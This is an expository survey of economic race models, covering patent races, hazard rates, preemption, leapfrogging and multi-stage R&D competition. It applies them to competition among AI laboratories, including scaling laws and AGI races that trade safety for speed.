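# Predictable scaling and random breakthroughs as assumptions in models of the AI race

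## What a race model assumes about effort and progress

A race model is a formal model in which rivals put effort into reaching a technology, or staying ahead in it, and gain from being in front. Economists developed the classic ones around 1980 to study patents, where the first inventor takes the reward and the others lose the money they spent. Researchers now apply these models to the competition among companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to build the most capable AI systems, asking how fast rivals will go, how long a leader stays in front, and how much safety the competitors give up.

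A race model's results depend a good deal on how it assumes effort turns into progress. In the classic patent race model, discovery is a random event that more spending makes more likely. Progress at AI laboratories seems steadier. They add computing power and get gains they can forecast fairly well, until somebody finds a better method and the forecast no longer holds.

### The parts of a race model

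Every race model has players, a form of effort, a rule for how effort becomes progress, a prize, and an assumption about what each player can observe about the others. The players are usually called firms, even when they represent AI laboratories.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds, so two years at half speed add as much as one year at full speed. Each firm earns a stream of profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A disaster, if one occurs, ends both firms' profits. Each firm can see how capable the other is, except in one variant where new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys them.

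Other modellers define effort and progress differently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines effort as the share of a firm's computing power that goes to capability research, which leaves less for customers or safety work. In the experimental game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a player advances 1 step a round by choosing "Safe" and 1.5 steps by choosing "Unsafe", and the player in front at the end wins a prize of 100.

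A modeller can settle most choices in a race model by looking at the industry in question. The rule linking effort to progress is harder to settle, and it can determine whether there is any competition to study. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) compare two older groups of models. In one group, past research has no effect on a firm's present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one succeeds. In the other, progress follows spending with certainty, and an arbitrarily small head start lets the leader keep its rivals out and behave as a monopolist. Fudenberg and colleagues regard both results as extremes and look for races in between.

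### One race under four rules

Suppose two firms, A and B, want to build a new kind of battery. At a normal pace, the work takes twenty months on average. A started ten months ago and has not finished. B starts today, and both work at the same pace from now on.

Under the first rule, the battery needs a single lucky find. This is usually described with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 5 percent a month makes the average wait twenty months. The probability of the event over a longer period is slightly less than the sum of the hazards. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent, not 12. If the hazard rate is constant, the process is memoryless, meaning that past effort without success does not change the chance of success from now on, just as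 ten tails in a row do not change the odds on the next toss of a fair coin. A's ten months of effort therefore give it no advantage, and B's chance of winning is one half. In general, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) sets out, a firm's chance of making the discovery first is its hazard rate divided by the sum of all the firms' hazard rates.

A random process need not be memoryless, though. Fudenberg and colleagues also study a race in which the hazard rate rises with experience. The firm that started earlier in that race remains the favourite as long as it keeps working, although the latecomer could win by chance.

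The second rule removes luck. The battery takes exactly twenty months of work and A has done ten, so A is certain to finish first, ten months before B. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, model this kind of project as a distance to cover, with a rate of advance that depends on current spending and shows diminishing returns. Their model has only one firm, but adding a rival may change less than one would expect, because Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a race to a finishing line often behaves exactly as if it were alone.

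Suppose instead that the work has two stages, each a random find with a hazard rate of 10 percent a month, so that it still takes twenty months on average, and that A has completed the first stage after its ten months. To win, B must complete its first stage before A completes its second, and then win the last stage with the two firms level. Each step has a chance of one half, so B's chance of winning is one quarter. If A were still in the first stage, B could finish that stage first and take the lead. This is leapfrogging, where a firm that was behind moves ahead without first catching up step by step. The example holds effort fixed, but real firms would adjust theirs. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the sequel to *Perfect Equilibrium* by the same two economists, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes.

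The fourth rule has no finishing line. Ten months from now a carmaker will choose a supplier, and the firm with more work behind it has better odds but no certainty. By then A will have done twenty months of work and B ten. If the odds follow the ratio of work done, B's chance is one third. A more general formula, with *a* and *b* for the work each firm has done, is

B's chance = *b*^*k* / (*a*^*k* + *b*^*k*)

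where *k* measures decisiveness, that is, how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the probability of winning. With *k* = 2, B's chance drops to one fifth. With *k* = 0 the carmaker might as well toss a coin, and as *k* grows very large B's chance shrinks towards zero, as under the second rule. One can get odds of this form by adding luck to effort: *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) derives them from a race in which each firm's arrival time depends on its effort and on a random shock with a particular skewed distribution. Gan's AI model belongs here too. Capability grows with computing power for certain, and the dates at which the firms arrive set only their odds of winning the commercial prize.

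| Rule | B's chance at equal pace | B's chance at twice A's pace |
|---|---|---|
| One random discovery | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Steady work to a known line | 0 | dead heat |
| Two uncertain stages | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| Contest on a fixed date (*k* = 1) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A ten-month lead gives no advantage under the first rule, but under the second it guarantees a win if the rival works at the same pace. With steady work to a known line, B gains nothing by going 90 percent faster, whereas under the other three rules any extra speed raises its chance of winning. When returns diminish, doubling the pace, as in the last column, takes a large increase in resources. In Gan's calibration, which is illustrative and does not estimate any real laboratory, a firm must quadruple its research computing power to double its pace at a given level of capability.

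*Optimal Sequential Contests* shows that if hazard rates are proportional to investment and firms are very patient, a patent race gives the same payoffs as a contest in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total investment. Someone who knew only what firms invested and who won could not tell a race for a random discovery from such a contest. To distinguish them, they would need to know whether work from earlier years still improves a firm's chances.

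### Three things a firm may not know

"Progress is uncertain" can mean that a firm does not know what its effort will yield, where the finish line is, or how far its rivals have progressed. A model may include any one of these uncertainties without the others.

Grossman and Shapiro distinguish how much progress effort produces from how much progress a project needs to succeed. When both are known, a firm that discounts the future spends more as the project nears completion. When the progress needed is unknown, spending follows the expected value of continuing. Spending rises throughout if each step without success makes the firm think success is closer. If repeated failures make the firm pessimistic, spending may fall, and the firm may give up. In a memoryless search, past effort does not change the chance of success, so the firm has no reason to change its spending before the discovery.

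Grossman and Shapiro point out that, for a single firm, certain progress towards a line at an unknown distance is mathematically equivalent to waiting for a breakthrough, provided that the chance of the breakthrough is current effort's contribution multiplied by a factor that depends on past progress. With a rival in the race, the two are no longer equivalent. Suppose the battery lies at the same unknown distance for both firms. A is ten months ahead at equal pace, so A crosses first wherever the line is. If each firm instead has its own line, at a random distance independent of the other's, B may well win, and its chance returns to one half if past search gives no information about how much remains.

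In some recent AI race experiments, progress is certain but the race ends at a random time. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players know exactly what each move yields, but not how many moves they have left to catch up. A race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

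Firms can also be uncertain about their rivals. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, called this market uncertainty, to distinguish it from technological uncertainty about how much effort a project requires. Their firm has only a probability distribution for the date when a competitor might bring out the same product. This threat can stop the firm from starting a project it would otherwise pursue. Once it has started, it plans to keep increasing its spending until somebody finishes, as long as further effort looks no less promising than before. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, combine secrecy with random progress. Each firm's invention improves by random increments that its rival cannot see, and each firm decides when to stop and file for a patent. Firms wait longer on average than they would if everyone's progress were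 public, because a firm that cannot see that a rival is about to file has less reason to rush. By contrast, secrecy in Fudenberg and Koh's AI model makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly, because the longer new capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds.

### Luck that hits one firm and luck that hits all

It also matters whose luck it is. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, give the algebra in a model of employees who compete for prizes from their employer. Employee *i* produces

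*y*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *η*

where *z*ᵢ depends on the employee's own effort and own luck, and *η* is a shock that hits everyone alike. In the difference between two employees' outputs *η* cancels, so the ranking depends only on the *z*'s, however violent the common shock may be.

A chip shortage that sets every laboratory back three months leaves their order unchanged, while a failed project at one laboratory can change it. Irregular progress across the whole industry is therefore weak evidence that leads are fragile, unless much of the irregularity is specific to individual laboratories. A shared shock preserves the gaps between laboratories only if it moves them all by the same amount. A newly published method that lifts all laboratories to the same level, for example, helps the one furthest behind the most.

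Firms can also share uncertainty about how hard the research is. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier two-stage model, by Choi, in which nobody knows the difficulty of the first stage. When one firm gets through, its rival falls behind but also learns that the problem is probably easier than it had feared. The AI models in Gan and in Fudenberg and Koh add a much harsher common shock, a catastrophe that wipes out every firm's stakes, including the leader's. In both models capability grows on schedule, and the randomness lies in the disaster and, in Gan, also in who gets the prize. The older approach, which treats breakthroughs themselves as random, is still in use. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), firms choose the entire probability distribution of their breakthrough times, and competition brings breakthroughs forward compared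 with what a planner acting for all the firms would choose.

### Why the question arises for AI

Gan defines compute as a laboratory's chips, data centres and electricity. Laboratories use it to serve customers, do safety research and train new models. To train a model, a computer adjusts a very large set of the model's internal numbers, step by step, so that the model does better on examples or tasks.

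A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's measured performance to compute, model size or data. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results, and estimate how a much larger model will score before paying to train it. Laboratories plan their biggest training runs this way. If AI progress depended only on such curves, the race would look like the battery project under the second rule, except that there is no agreed finish line.

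Some of the largest gains came from algorithmic advances, which are changes of method that yield the same performance from less compute, or performance that compute alone did not yield. The best-known example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. No curve fitted to the older designs would have predicted it. A breakthrough is a single advance large enough to change who leads the race.

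Effective compute puts hardware and methods on one scale. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a laboratory that doubles its compute and also halves the compute its methods need has four times as much effective compute as before. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(physical compute) + log(efficiency)

Spending raises the first term on the right fairly predictably. Research raises the second in steps of uneven size, and each step may stay inside one laboratory or spread to all of them. If one laboratory has 100 units of compute and a rival has 150, and both use the same methods, the rival leads by 50%. If the smaller laboratory then doubles its efficiency, it has the equivalent of 200 units and leads until the rival copies the new method, finds one of its own, or buys a third more hardware.

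## Discovery as a random arrival: the classic patent race

The classic patent race uses the first of the four rules above, the single lucky find, and assumes that each firm's spending determines its hazard rate. Economists used this model mainly to ask whether more competitors lead to more research, and whether that research is worth its cost.

### From hazard rates to odds

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), firm *i* spends *x*ᵢ and obtains a constant hazard rate *h*(*x*ᵢ). The rate rises with spending, possibly with increasing returns at first but eventually with diminishing returns. Because the hazard rate is constant, the waiting time is exponential. The chance that the firm has found nothing after *t* years is e^(−*h*(*x*ᵢ)*t*), and its average wait is 1/*h*(*x*ᵢ) years.

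If *n* firms search independently, the chance that none of them has succeeded by time *t* is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is e^(−*Ht*), where

*H* = *h*(*x*₁) + *h*(*x*₂) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ)

The date of the first discovery is therefore exponential too, with hazard rate *H* and an average wait of 1/*H*.

To see why a firm's chance of winning is its share of *H*, take any brief interval d*t* in which the race is still open. Firm *i* succeeds in it with probability *h*(*x*ᵢ)d*t*, and somebody succeeds with probability *H*d*t*. If the discovery comes in that interval, it belongs to firm *i* with probability *h*(*x*ᵢ)/*H*. This ratio is the same in every interval, so it is also the firm's chance of winning the whole race. The chance that firm *i* has won by time *t* is

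[*h*(*x*ᵢ)/*H*] × (1 − e^(−*Ht*))

Suppose two firms, A and B, each have a hazard rate *h* of 0.2 a year. Alone, either would wait five years on average. Their combined rate is 0.4, so the first discovery takes 2.5 years on average, and each firm has a 50 percent chance of making it. If *h* grows with the square root of spending and A doubles its spending, A's rate rises to about 0.283, its chance of winning rises to about 59 percent, and the average wait for the first discovery falls to about 2.1 years.

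### Paying once or paying until someone wins

A firm's gain from better odds depends on when it pays for them. Let *V* be the value of the prize on the day of discovery, *r* the interest rate, and *a* the sum of the rivals' hazard rates. At time *t*, the race is still open with probability e^(−(*a*+*h*)*t*). While it is open, the firm wins at rate *h*, and discounting multiplies the prize by e^(−*rt*). Multiplying these terms and integrating over all dates gives an expected discounted prize of *Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*).

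Loury's firm pays *x* once, at the outset:

payoff = *Vh*(*x*)/(*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, make *x* a yearly cost that stops as soon as anybody wins, and add a fixed entry cost *F*:

payoff = (*Vh*(*x*) − *x*)/(*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *F*

This small change reverses the effect of competition on each firm's effort. In Loury's version, a firm raises its spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. Writing *h*′ for the extra hazard which that dollar buys, the condition is

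*Vh*′(*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*)² = 1

When rivals join, *a* rises, and the left side falls if *h* is smaller than *a* + *r*. This condition holds for two or more identical firms, because even one rival has a hazard rate equal to the firm's own. Every firm then spends less, because the last dollar no longer pays for itself. A firm would respond to stronger rivals by spending more only if its hazard rate exceeded its rivals' combined rates plus the interest rate.

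In Lee and Wilde's version, the condition can take a simpler form:

*h*′(*V* − *W*) = 1, where *W* = (*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*)

*W* is the value of still being in the race. A firm that makes the discovery exchanges *W* for *V*, so success adds *V* − *W*. New rivals lower *W* but don't change *V*, which increases the gain from success and leads every firm to spend more.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the difference to whether a firm can stop spending when a rival wins. Loury's firm commits its money up front, so a new rival lowers its expected reward but not its cost. A new rival also lowers the expected cost for Lee and Wilde's firm, because that firm stops paying once a rival wins.

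For example, suppose *h*(*x*) = 0.2√*x* and the interest rate is 5 percent. Two firms will choose to spend 1 unit each if the prize is 8.1 in Loury's model and 14 in Lee and Wilde's.

| Firms | Loury: each firm's single payment | Average wait (years) | Lee and Wilde: each firm's yearly payment | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 1.31 | 1.5 |
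| 5 | 0.62 | 1.3 | 1.57 | 0.8 |

In both models, the discovery comes sooner when more firms compete. In Loury's, each firm spends less as firms are added, but their total spending rises from 2 units to about 3.1.

Reinganum considers the yearly cost more realistic, since a firm that has lost the race for a patent can stop work and would do so. AI laboratories have both kinds of cost. A finished data centre resembles Loury's single payment, although its owner can put it to other uses. Salaries and rented chips are closer to Lee and Wilde's yearly cost. How a laboratory responds to a new competitor may therefore depend on how much of its spending it could still cancel.

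### Why the firms spend too much

Even when the prize equals the discovery's value to society, Loury finds that each firm spends more than a planner would choose for it, because its spending partly buys a better chance of taking the prize from another firm. In the firm's condition, the return on the last dollar contains the term *a* + *r*. The planner's condition has only *r*, because the planner gains only from having the discovery sooner, no matter who makes it.

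For the two firms in the table, *a* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.05, so four fifths of the return on a firm's last dollar comes at its rival's expense. A planner would have each firm spend about 0.3 units instead of 1, and would accept an average wait of 4.5 years.

Free entry adds to the waste. If returns diminish from the first dollar, every entrant in Loury's model expects a profit, however many firms are already searching, so entry never stops. If returns increase at first, firms enter until expected profit falls to zero, which is still too many firms. Each also spends less than the amount that would give the highest hazard rate per dollar. Lee and Wilde attribute this underspending per firm, and the fall in each firm's effort, to Loury's assumption that firms pay for research once. Total spending is too high in their version too, because each firm ignores how its effort lowers its rivals' payoffs.

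Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, separate competition in research from competition in selling existing products. Competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, whereas competition in selling existing products lowers it compared with monopoly. They also find that the market may lead firms to do research that is too fast and takes too few risks, so a race can be wasteful in the kind of research it favours as well as in the amount.

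These results concern the firms' own costs and benefits. If a discovery also helps people who never pay for it, the firms may spend too little despite the race. If it endangers outsiders, the case for a slower race is stronger than Loury's calculation suggests.

### Firms that can change their plans

Loury's firms choose their spending once, and Lee and Wilde's firms spend at a constant rate until one of them wins. Reinganum lets each firm adjust its effort at every moment, based on the date and how much knowledge every firm has accumulated. Effort adds to knowledge with certainty, but the amount of knowledge the discovery requires is random, with an exponential distribution. As long as the invention is incomplete, the next piece of knowledge is therefore equally likely to complete it however much the firm already knows. The hazard rate is *λu*, where *u* is the firm's current effort and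 *λ* is the productivity of that effort.

Although firms may react to each other's knowledge, in equilibrium they ignore it, and their effort depends only on the date. When the winner takes everything, costs rise with the square of effort, and there is no deadline, the solution reduces to

*u* = [2(*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1)] × *λP*e^(*rt*)

where *P* is the present value of the prize. The fraction is 2/3 with two firms and 4/5 with three, and it approaches 1 as more join. Rivals therefore raise each firm's effort, as in Lee and Wilde, but never to more than one and a half times the two-firm level.

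Effort also grows at the interest rate because Reinganum keeps the prize's present value the same whenever the discovery occurs, so the prize grows every year in current money. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, solves the memoryless case again with an ordinary discounted prize and no deadline, and finds constant effort.

Reinganum also lets the losers earn something by copying the winner. The more an imitator earns, the less effort everyone makes. Firms still make some effort even when copying pays as well as inventing, because a firm that waits may find that no rival ever succeeds. If progress were certain, each firm would prefer to wait for the other, and the game would have no equilibrium.

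Imitation can reverse the effect of competition again. In one of Reinganum's examples, the inventor and imitators end up sharing the market equally, and each earns 4/(*n* + 1)² of what a patent would have been worth. That is four ninths with two firms and one quarter with three. This shrinking payoff outweighs the pressure to be first, so each firm's effort falls as rivals join. Lee and Wilde's result therefore requires both yearly costs and a prize that the winner can largely keep.

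### A head start without a lead

If A and B again each have a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, but A starts three years before B, A's chance of finishing before B enters is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent. If A has not finished by then, each firm has an even chance of winning. Before the search begins, A's total chance of winning is therefore about 73 percent.

The early start is valuable only because nobody else could win during those three years. No firm in this model can have a lead, meaning an advantage carried forward from past work, so Fudenberg and colleagues hold that such a contest is not a race.

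For this reason, the model cannot show how long a leading AI laboratory will stay ahead, whether the others will give up, or whether the leader can slow down without being overtaken. It can still be used to estimate how much research a prize will attract, or how the number of competitors affects the expected date of discovery.

### When past work counts

An earlier start gives a firm a lead in the example if each firm's hazard rate instead starts at 0.2 a year and rises by 0.05 with every year of work. If A has searched for three years without success when B enters, A's rate is 0.35 and B's is 0.2. Both rates then rise at the same pace, and A wins about 61 percent of the time instead of 50.

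This calculation assumes that neither firm changes its effort. Doraszelski works out what happens when they do. The hazard rate in his model is

hazard = *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*

where *u* is current effort, *z* is the firm's stock of knowledge, and *γ* measures how much that stock contributes. With *γ* = 0 the race is memoryless. Effort adds to the stock, and forgetting reduces it in proportion to its size, for example when experienced staff leave. The exponent *ψ* sets the returns to knowledge: at 1 each extra unit adds the same amount to the hazard rate, and above 1 each adds more than the one before.

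Firms in this model make an effort because it may bring the discovery now and because it adds to knowledge that may bring the discovery later. But a firm that already has a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of succeeding without much new effort, so it can spend less. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. When *ψ* is 1, the firm behind always spends more than the firm in front, and the gap in knowledge narrows.

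The gap between the firms does not narrow enough to make the race even. In one simulation, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock at which both firms would eventually settle, and the follower starts with nothing. The follower wins 14 percent of the races that end almost at once and 28 percent over the longer run. The leader keeps the better odds throughout, which is why it can ease off.

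With increasing returns to knowledge, the pattern is less regular. A follower with very little knowledge may spend less than the leader at first and try to catch up only after building up some knowledge. Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with *ψ* = 1 and half with *ψ* = 2, and excluded a few percent because of numerical problems. Among the remaining cases, the follower outspent the leader at every point in all those with *ψ* = 1, but in only 13 percent of those with *ψ* = 2. The knowledge gap always closed in 68 percent of the remaining *ψ* = 2 cases.

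Much of this depends on the formula adding old knowledge to current effort, which lets a leader work less and rely on what it already knows. Doraszelski concedes that if the two were multiplied, so that knowledge was useless without current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working, and its advantage might grow. Multiplication seems at least as plausible for AI. Experience with earlier models probably makes the next training run more productive, but it doesn't produce a new model unless somebody pays for the run.

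The evidence on who works harder is mixed. Doraszelski cites a study of high-end computers, in which firms that had fallen behind the technological frontier tried to catch up, and studies of disk drives, in which firms trailing the leader were more inclined to innovate. In the laboratory experiment *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, by contrast, players made the most effort when tied, less when leading, and least when behind. But they were trying to reach a target level of knowledge, so the result bears more on races to a known finish line than on Doraszelski's random discovery.

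### A race for AGI with a choice between speed and safety

In the classic models, the only drawback of faster research is its cost. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, as in a patent race. Safety work reduces the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

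Their result on the number of firms concerns how firms use resources, whereas Loury, and Lee and Wilde, study how much firms spend. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed. Development then accelerates, and the probability of catastrophe, given that somebody builds AGI, rises.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

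A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that without a catastrophe, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. Suppose also that a catastrophe is worth −40 to every firm and has a probability of one quarter whoever wins. AGI is then worth −2.5 on average to the winner and −10 to a loser. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects a rival to build it does better by building it first.

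In the model, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of catastrophe only when the number of competitors is above the critical size. With fewer competitors, extra resources can lower the risk by letting firms improve safety as well as speed, so restricting computing power may backfire.

UChicago Harris reports that a firm can make the whole race safer by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too. The older models differ on whether competitors would respond this way. In Lee and Wilde's model, a rival's lower hazard rate puts less pressure on the other firms, so they slow down. In Loury's, if the firms start identical, a modest slowdown by one makes the others' spending more profitable, so they speed up.

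## Steady progress toward a known line: why a small lead can end a race

In a memoryless race, a head start gives no advantage once the rival has entered. But if effort always adds progress and each firm can see the other's progress, a one-step head start can be enough for preemption, meaning that one firm's position makes its rival give up or hold back.

### Ten steps and a lead of one

Suppose a product takes ten steps to develop. Firm A has taken one step and firm B none. In each round a firm can stand still at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 3. The first firm to finish wins a prize of 40. If both finish in the same round, the one that has taken more steps wins, and a coin toss decides an exact tie. Fudenberg and colleagues use these rules with general costs and a general prize, but for now suppose that A sees B's move in each round before making its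 own.

Backward induction solves the game by working back from the last round. Suppose A has one step left and B has two. B could finish by taking two steps, but A would foresee this and also take two, reaching eleven steps to B's ten. A would win and B would have spent 3 for nothing, so B gives up. When A has two or three steps left and B has one more than A, A can keep its lead whatever B does, and then either wins or reaches a position where B gives up. The same argument carries back to the start of the race.

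A's lead deters B only if A would pay to keep it. At the start, A has nine steps left and B has ten. If B takes two steps and A matches it, A pays 3, B gives up, and A takes its last seven steps at a cost of 1 each. A's profit is 40 − 3 − 7 = 30. If A takes only one step, the firms are level with eight steps left. Both would then take two steps a round for four rounds, at a cost of 12 each, for an even chance of the prize. That is worth 20 − 12 = 8 to A, or 7 after paying for its first step. A gains 23 by matching, so B can expect A to match.

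B therefore stops at once, and A slows to the pace of a monopolist. A takes nine steps in nine rounds and earns a profit of 31. If the firms had started level, both would have gone at full speed and finished in five rounds, each with an expected profit of 5. The prize is therefore large enough for two firms to compete over, and B leaves because A can answer every move it makes.

### Firms that are not alike

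The example assumes that progress is certain, positions are visible, the finishing line is fixed, no firm can jump ahead, and costs are equal. The assumption of equal costs matters least. In Harris and Vickers's model, firms take turns deciding how far to move, and they can differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they turn money into progress. Vickers (1985) sets out the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*.

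Each firm has a longest distance it could cover in a single move without paying more than the prize is worth to it. If A is close enough to finish in one such move and B is not, B has lost and A is safe, because B would need at least two moves and A would finish between them. The next step is to find how far back A could start and still reach a safe position in one move without making a loss overall. Repeating this step eventually classifies every pair of positions as safe for A, safe for B, too far from the line for either firm to try, or in a zone where whichever firm moves first jumps to safety. Rivalry can affect the winner only in that first jump, after which the winner moves as if it were alone.

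The zones where the first move matters shrink as the time between moves gets shorter, provided that a firm cannot cover much ground in an instant however much it spends. In the limit, a single boundary separates the positions from which A wins from those from which B wins. If the firms are equally patient and speed is proportional to spending raised to a power *η* between 0 and 1, Vickers's formula for the boundary reduces to

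*Y* = (*w*/*v*)^*η* × *X*

where *X* and *Y* are the distances of A and B from the line, and *v* and *w* are what the prize is worth to A and B. A wins if B is further away than *Y* and the line is near enough for A to make a profit. If *η* is one half and the prize is worth four times as much to A, the boundary is *Y* = *X*/2. A can then start almost twice as far from the line as B and still make B give up.

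Vickers also considers a firm that gains nothing from winning and only wants to stop its rival, such as a monopolist protecting its market. This firm only has to be close enough to the finishing line to get there first if the challenger starts to run. It may therefore deter a challenger that is closer to the line, is more efficient and has more at stake, in which case both firms stand still and neither makes the discovery.

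### When the leader sees too late

In the race that Fudenberg and colleagues analyse, both firms choose at the same time and see each other's move only after the round. This lag gives B a chance. If A were certain to take one step, B could take two and draw level. If A were certain to take two, B would give up, and A would be paying for speed it did not need. Because either firm would do worse if its move were predictable, both choose at random in equilibrium.

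With the numbers above, trying to draw level costs B 3, and succeeding with eight steps left is worth 8. B is therefore indifferent between trying and giving up when the probability that A takes only one step is 3/8. B's probability of giving up must in turn make A indifferent between taking one step and two. Working back from the finish gives a probability of about 96 percent that B gives up in the first round. Otherwise B takes two steps. B draws level in that round less than 2 percent of the time, and A wins the race more than 99 percent of the time.

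The lag changes A's behaviour more than it changes the outcome. A now goes at full speed in the first round with probability 5/8, to guard against an attack that rarely comes, and its expected profit falls from 31 to about 30.

If B is two steps behind, it gives up as before, because taking two steps against A's one would still leave it behind. B would also give up if the prize were 28 instead of 40, since drawing level would then be worth only 2. A larger prize makes both firms work harder on average and lets the follower compete from further from the line. In long races that start level, firms begin with a burst of research that lasts until one gets ahead. On average, this burst uses up the profit the winner goes on to make.

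If the lag is half as long, B competes only when it is within half a step of A. Fudenberg and colleagues find that as the lag approaches zero, any lead ends the race. How large a lead B can contest therefore depends on how much ground it can gain before A finds out.

### Luck and the chance to overtake

Fudenberg and colleagues show that, in their model, the chance of a lucky discovery is not enough to keep a follower in the race. All active firms work at the same fixed pace, and their hazard rates rise with experience. Research loses money at first, when a discovery is unlikely, and makes money later. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms that both stayed to the end would each make a loss.

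Suppose A starts slightly earlier. If both firms keep going, A will be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a rival. From then on A will not leave, and B, with less experience, would lose money by staying. B can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it never starts. This happens even if B's chance of winning would have been almost as good as A's, because B can never become the favourite.

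An uncertain intermediate stage gives the follower, B, a chance to overtake the leader, A. In the two-stage race of Fudenberg and colleagues, B can do so by completing the first stage before A, and A may then quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, B stays out from the beginning, competes until a certain date, or keeps going unless A completes the first stage early. Completing the first stage can be worth less to B later in the race, because by then A has enough experience to stay in against a rival that is ahead, whereas earlier it would have quit.

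All these models have a fixed finishing line. Vickers reports that an equilibrium also exists when the firms know the gap between them but not how far away the line is, although he and Harris could not work out how the firms would behave.

### Who works harder

When every stage is uncertain, the follower often stays in the race, and the question is how hard each firm works. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) divide Lee and Wilde's race into two equally difficult stages. Each firm can see which stage the other has reached and pays a fixed cost to stay active. They find that the leader always works harder than the follower. If the follower catches up, both speed up, because the leader now has more to lose and the follower has more to gain.

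The effect of one firm first pulling ahead is less clear. The new leader is closer to the prize, which encourages it to work harder if it discounts the future. But its rival may ease off or quit, which relieves some of the pressure on the leader. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader typically sped up and the follower slowed down. The follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs or the discount rate were high, the prize was small, or speeding up was expensive. The follower never sped up in the simulations, although Grossman and Shapiro construct a simple example in which it would.

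The leader could also close the gap by selling its first-stage result to the follower. This saves the follower from repeating the leader's work, and two laboratories may make the final discovery more cheaply than one working very fast. But Grossman and Shapiro find that the sale can reduce the firms' combined profits, because it puts both in the last stage together, where they compete hardest. A patent on the first-stage result would instead force the loser to stop there. That avoids a costly second stage, but in some of their simulations it made the first stage so much more competitive that the firms were worse off overall.

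Vickers calculates each competitor's effort in a race with three uncertain stages, no discounting, and a running cost equal to half the square of effort. Effort is the hazard rate for completing the next stage. The table gives his results for a prize worth 1, and A's chance of winning, calculated from the efforts.

| Stages left for A and B | A's effort | B's effort | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
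| 3 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

The first firm to complete a stage goes on to win 77 percent of the time. If both firms always worked equally hard, the early leader would win 69 percent of the time, so the follower's discouragement makes the lead more secure. A leader that gets two stages ahead can relax, and the firms' combined effort falls to 60 percent below its starting level. If the follower catches up when each firm has one stage left, both work harder than at any other point in the race.

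Vickers also models a tug-of-war, won by the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. A leader *n* stages ahead is 2^*n* times as likely as the follower to complete the next stage. If a three-stage lead is enough to win, a firm that is one stage ahead wins about 81 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if both firms worked equally hard. The main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* is also one-dimensional and has the same general pattern.

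Doraszelski found nearly the reverse, because the leader in his model can work less and rely on the knowledge it has already accumulated. In a race with stages, the leader has less work left than its rival but still has to do it.

### Races without a last step

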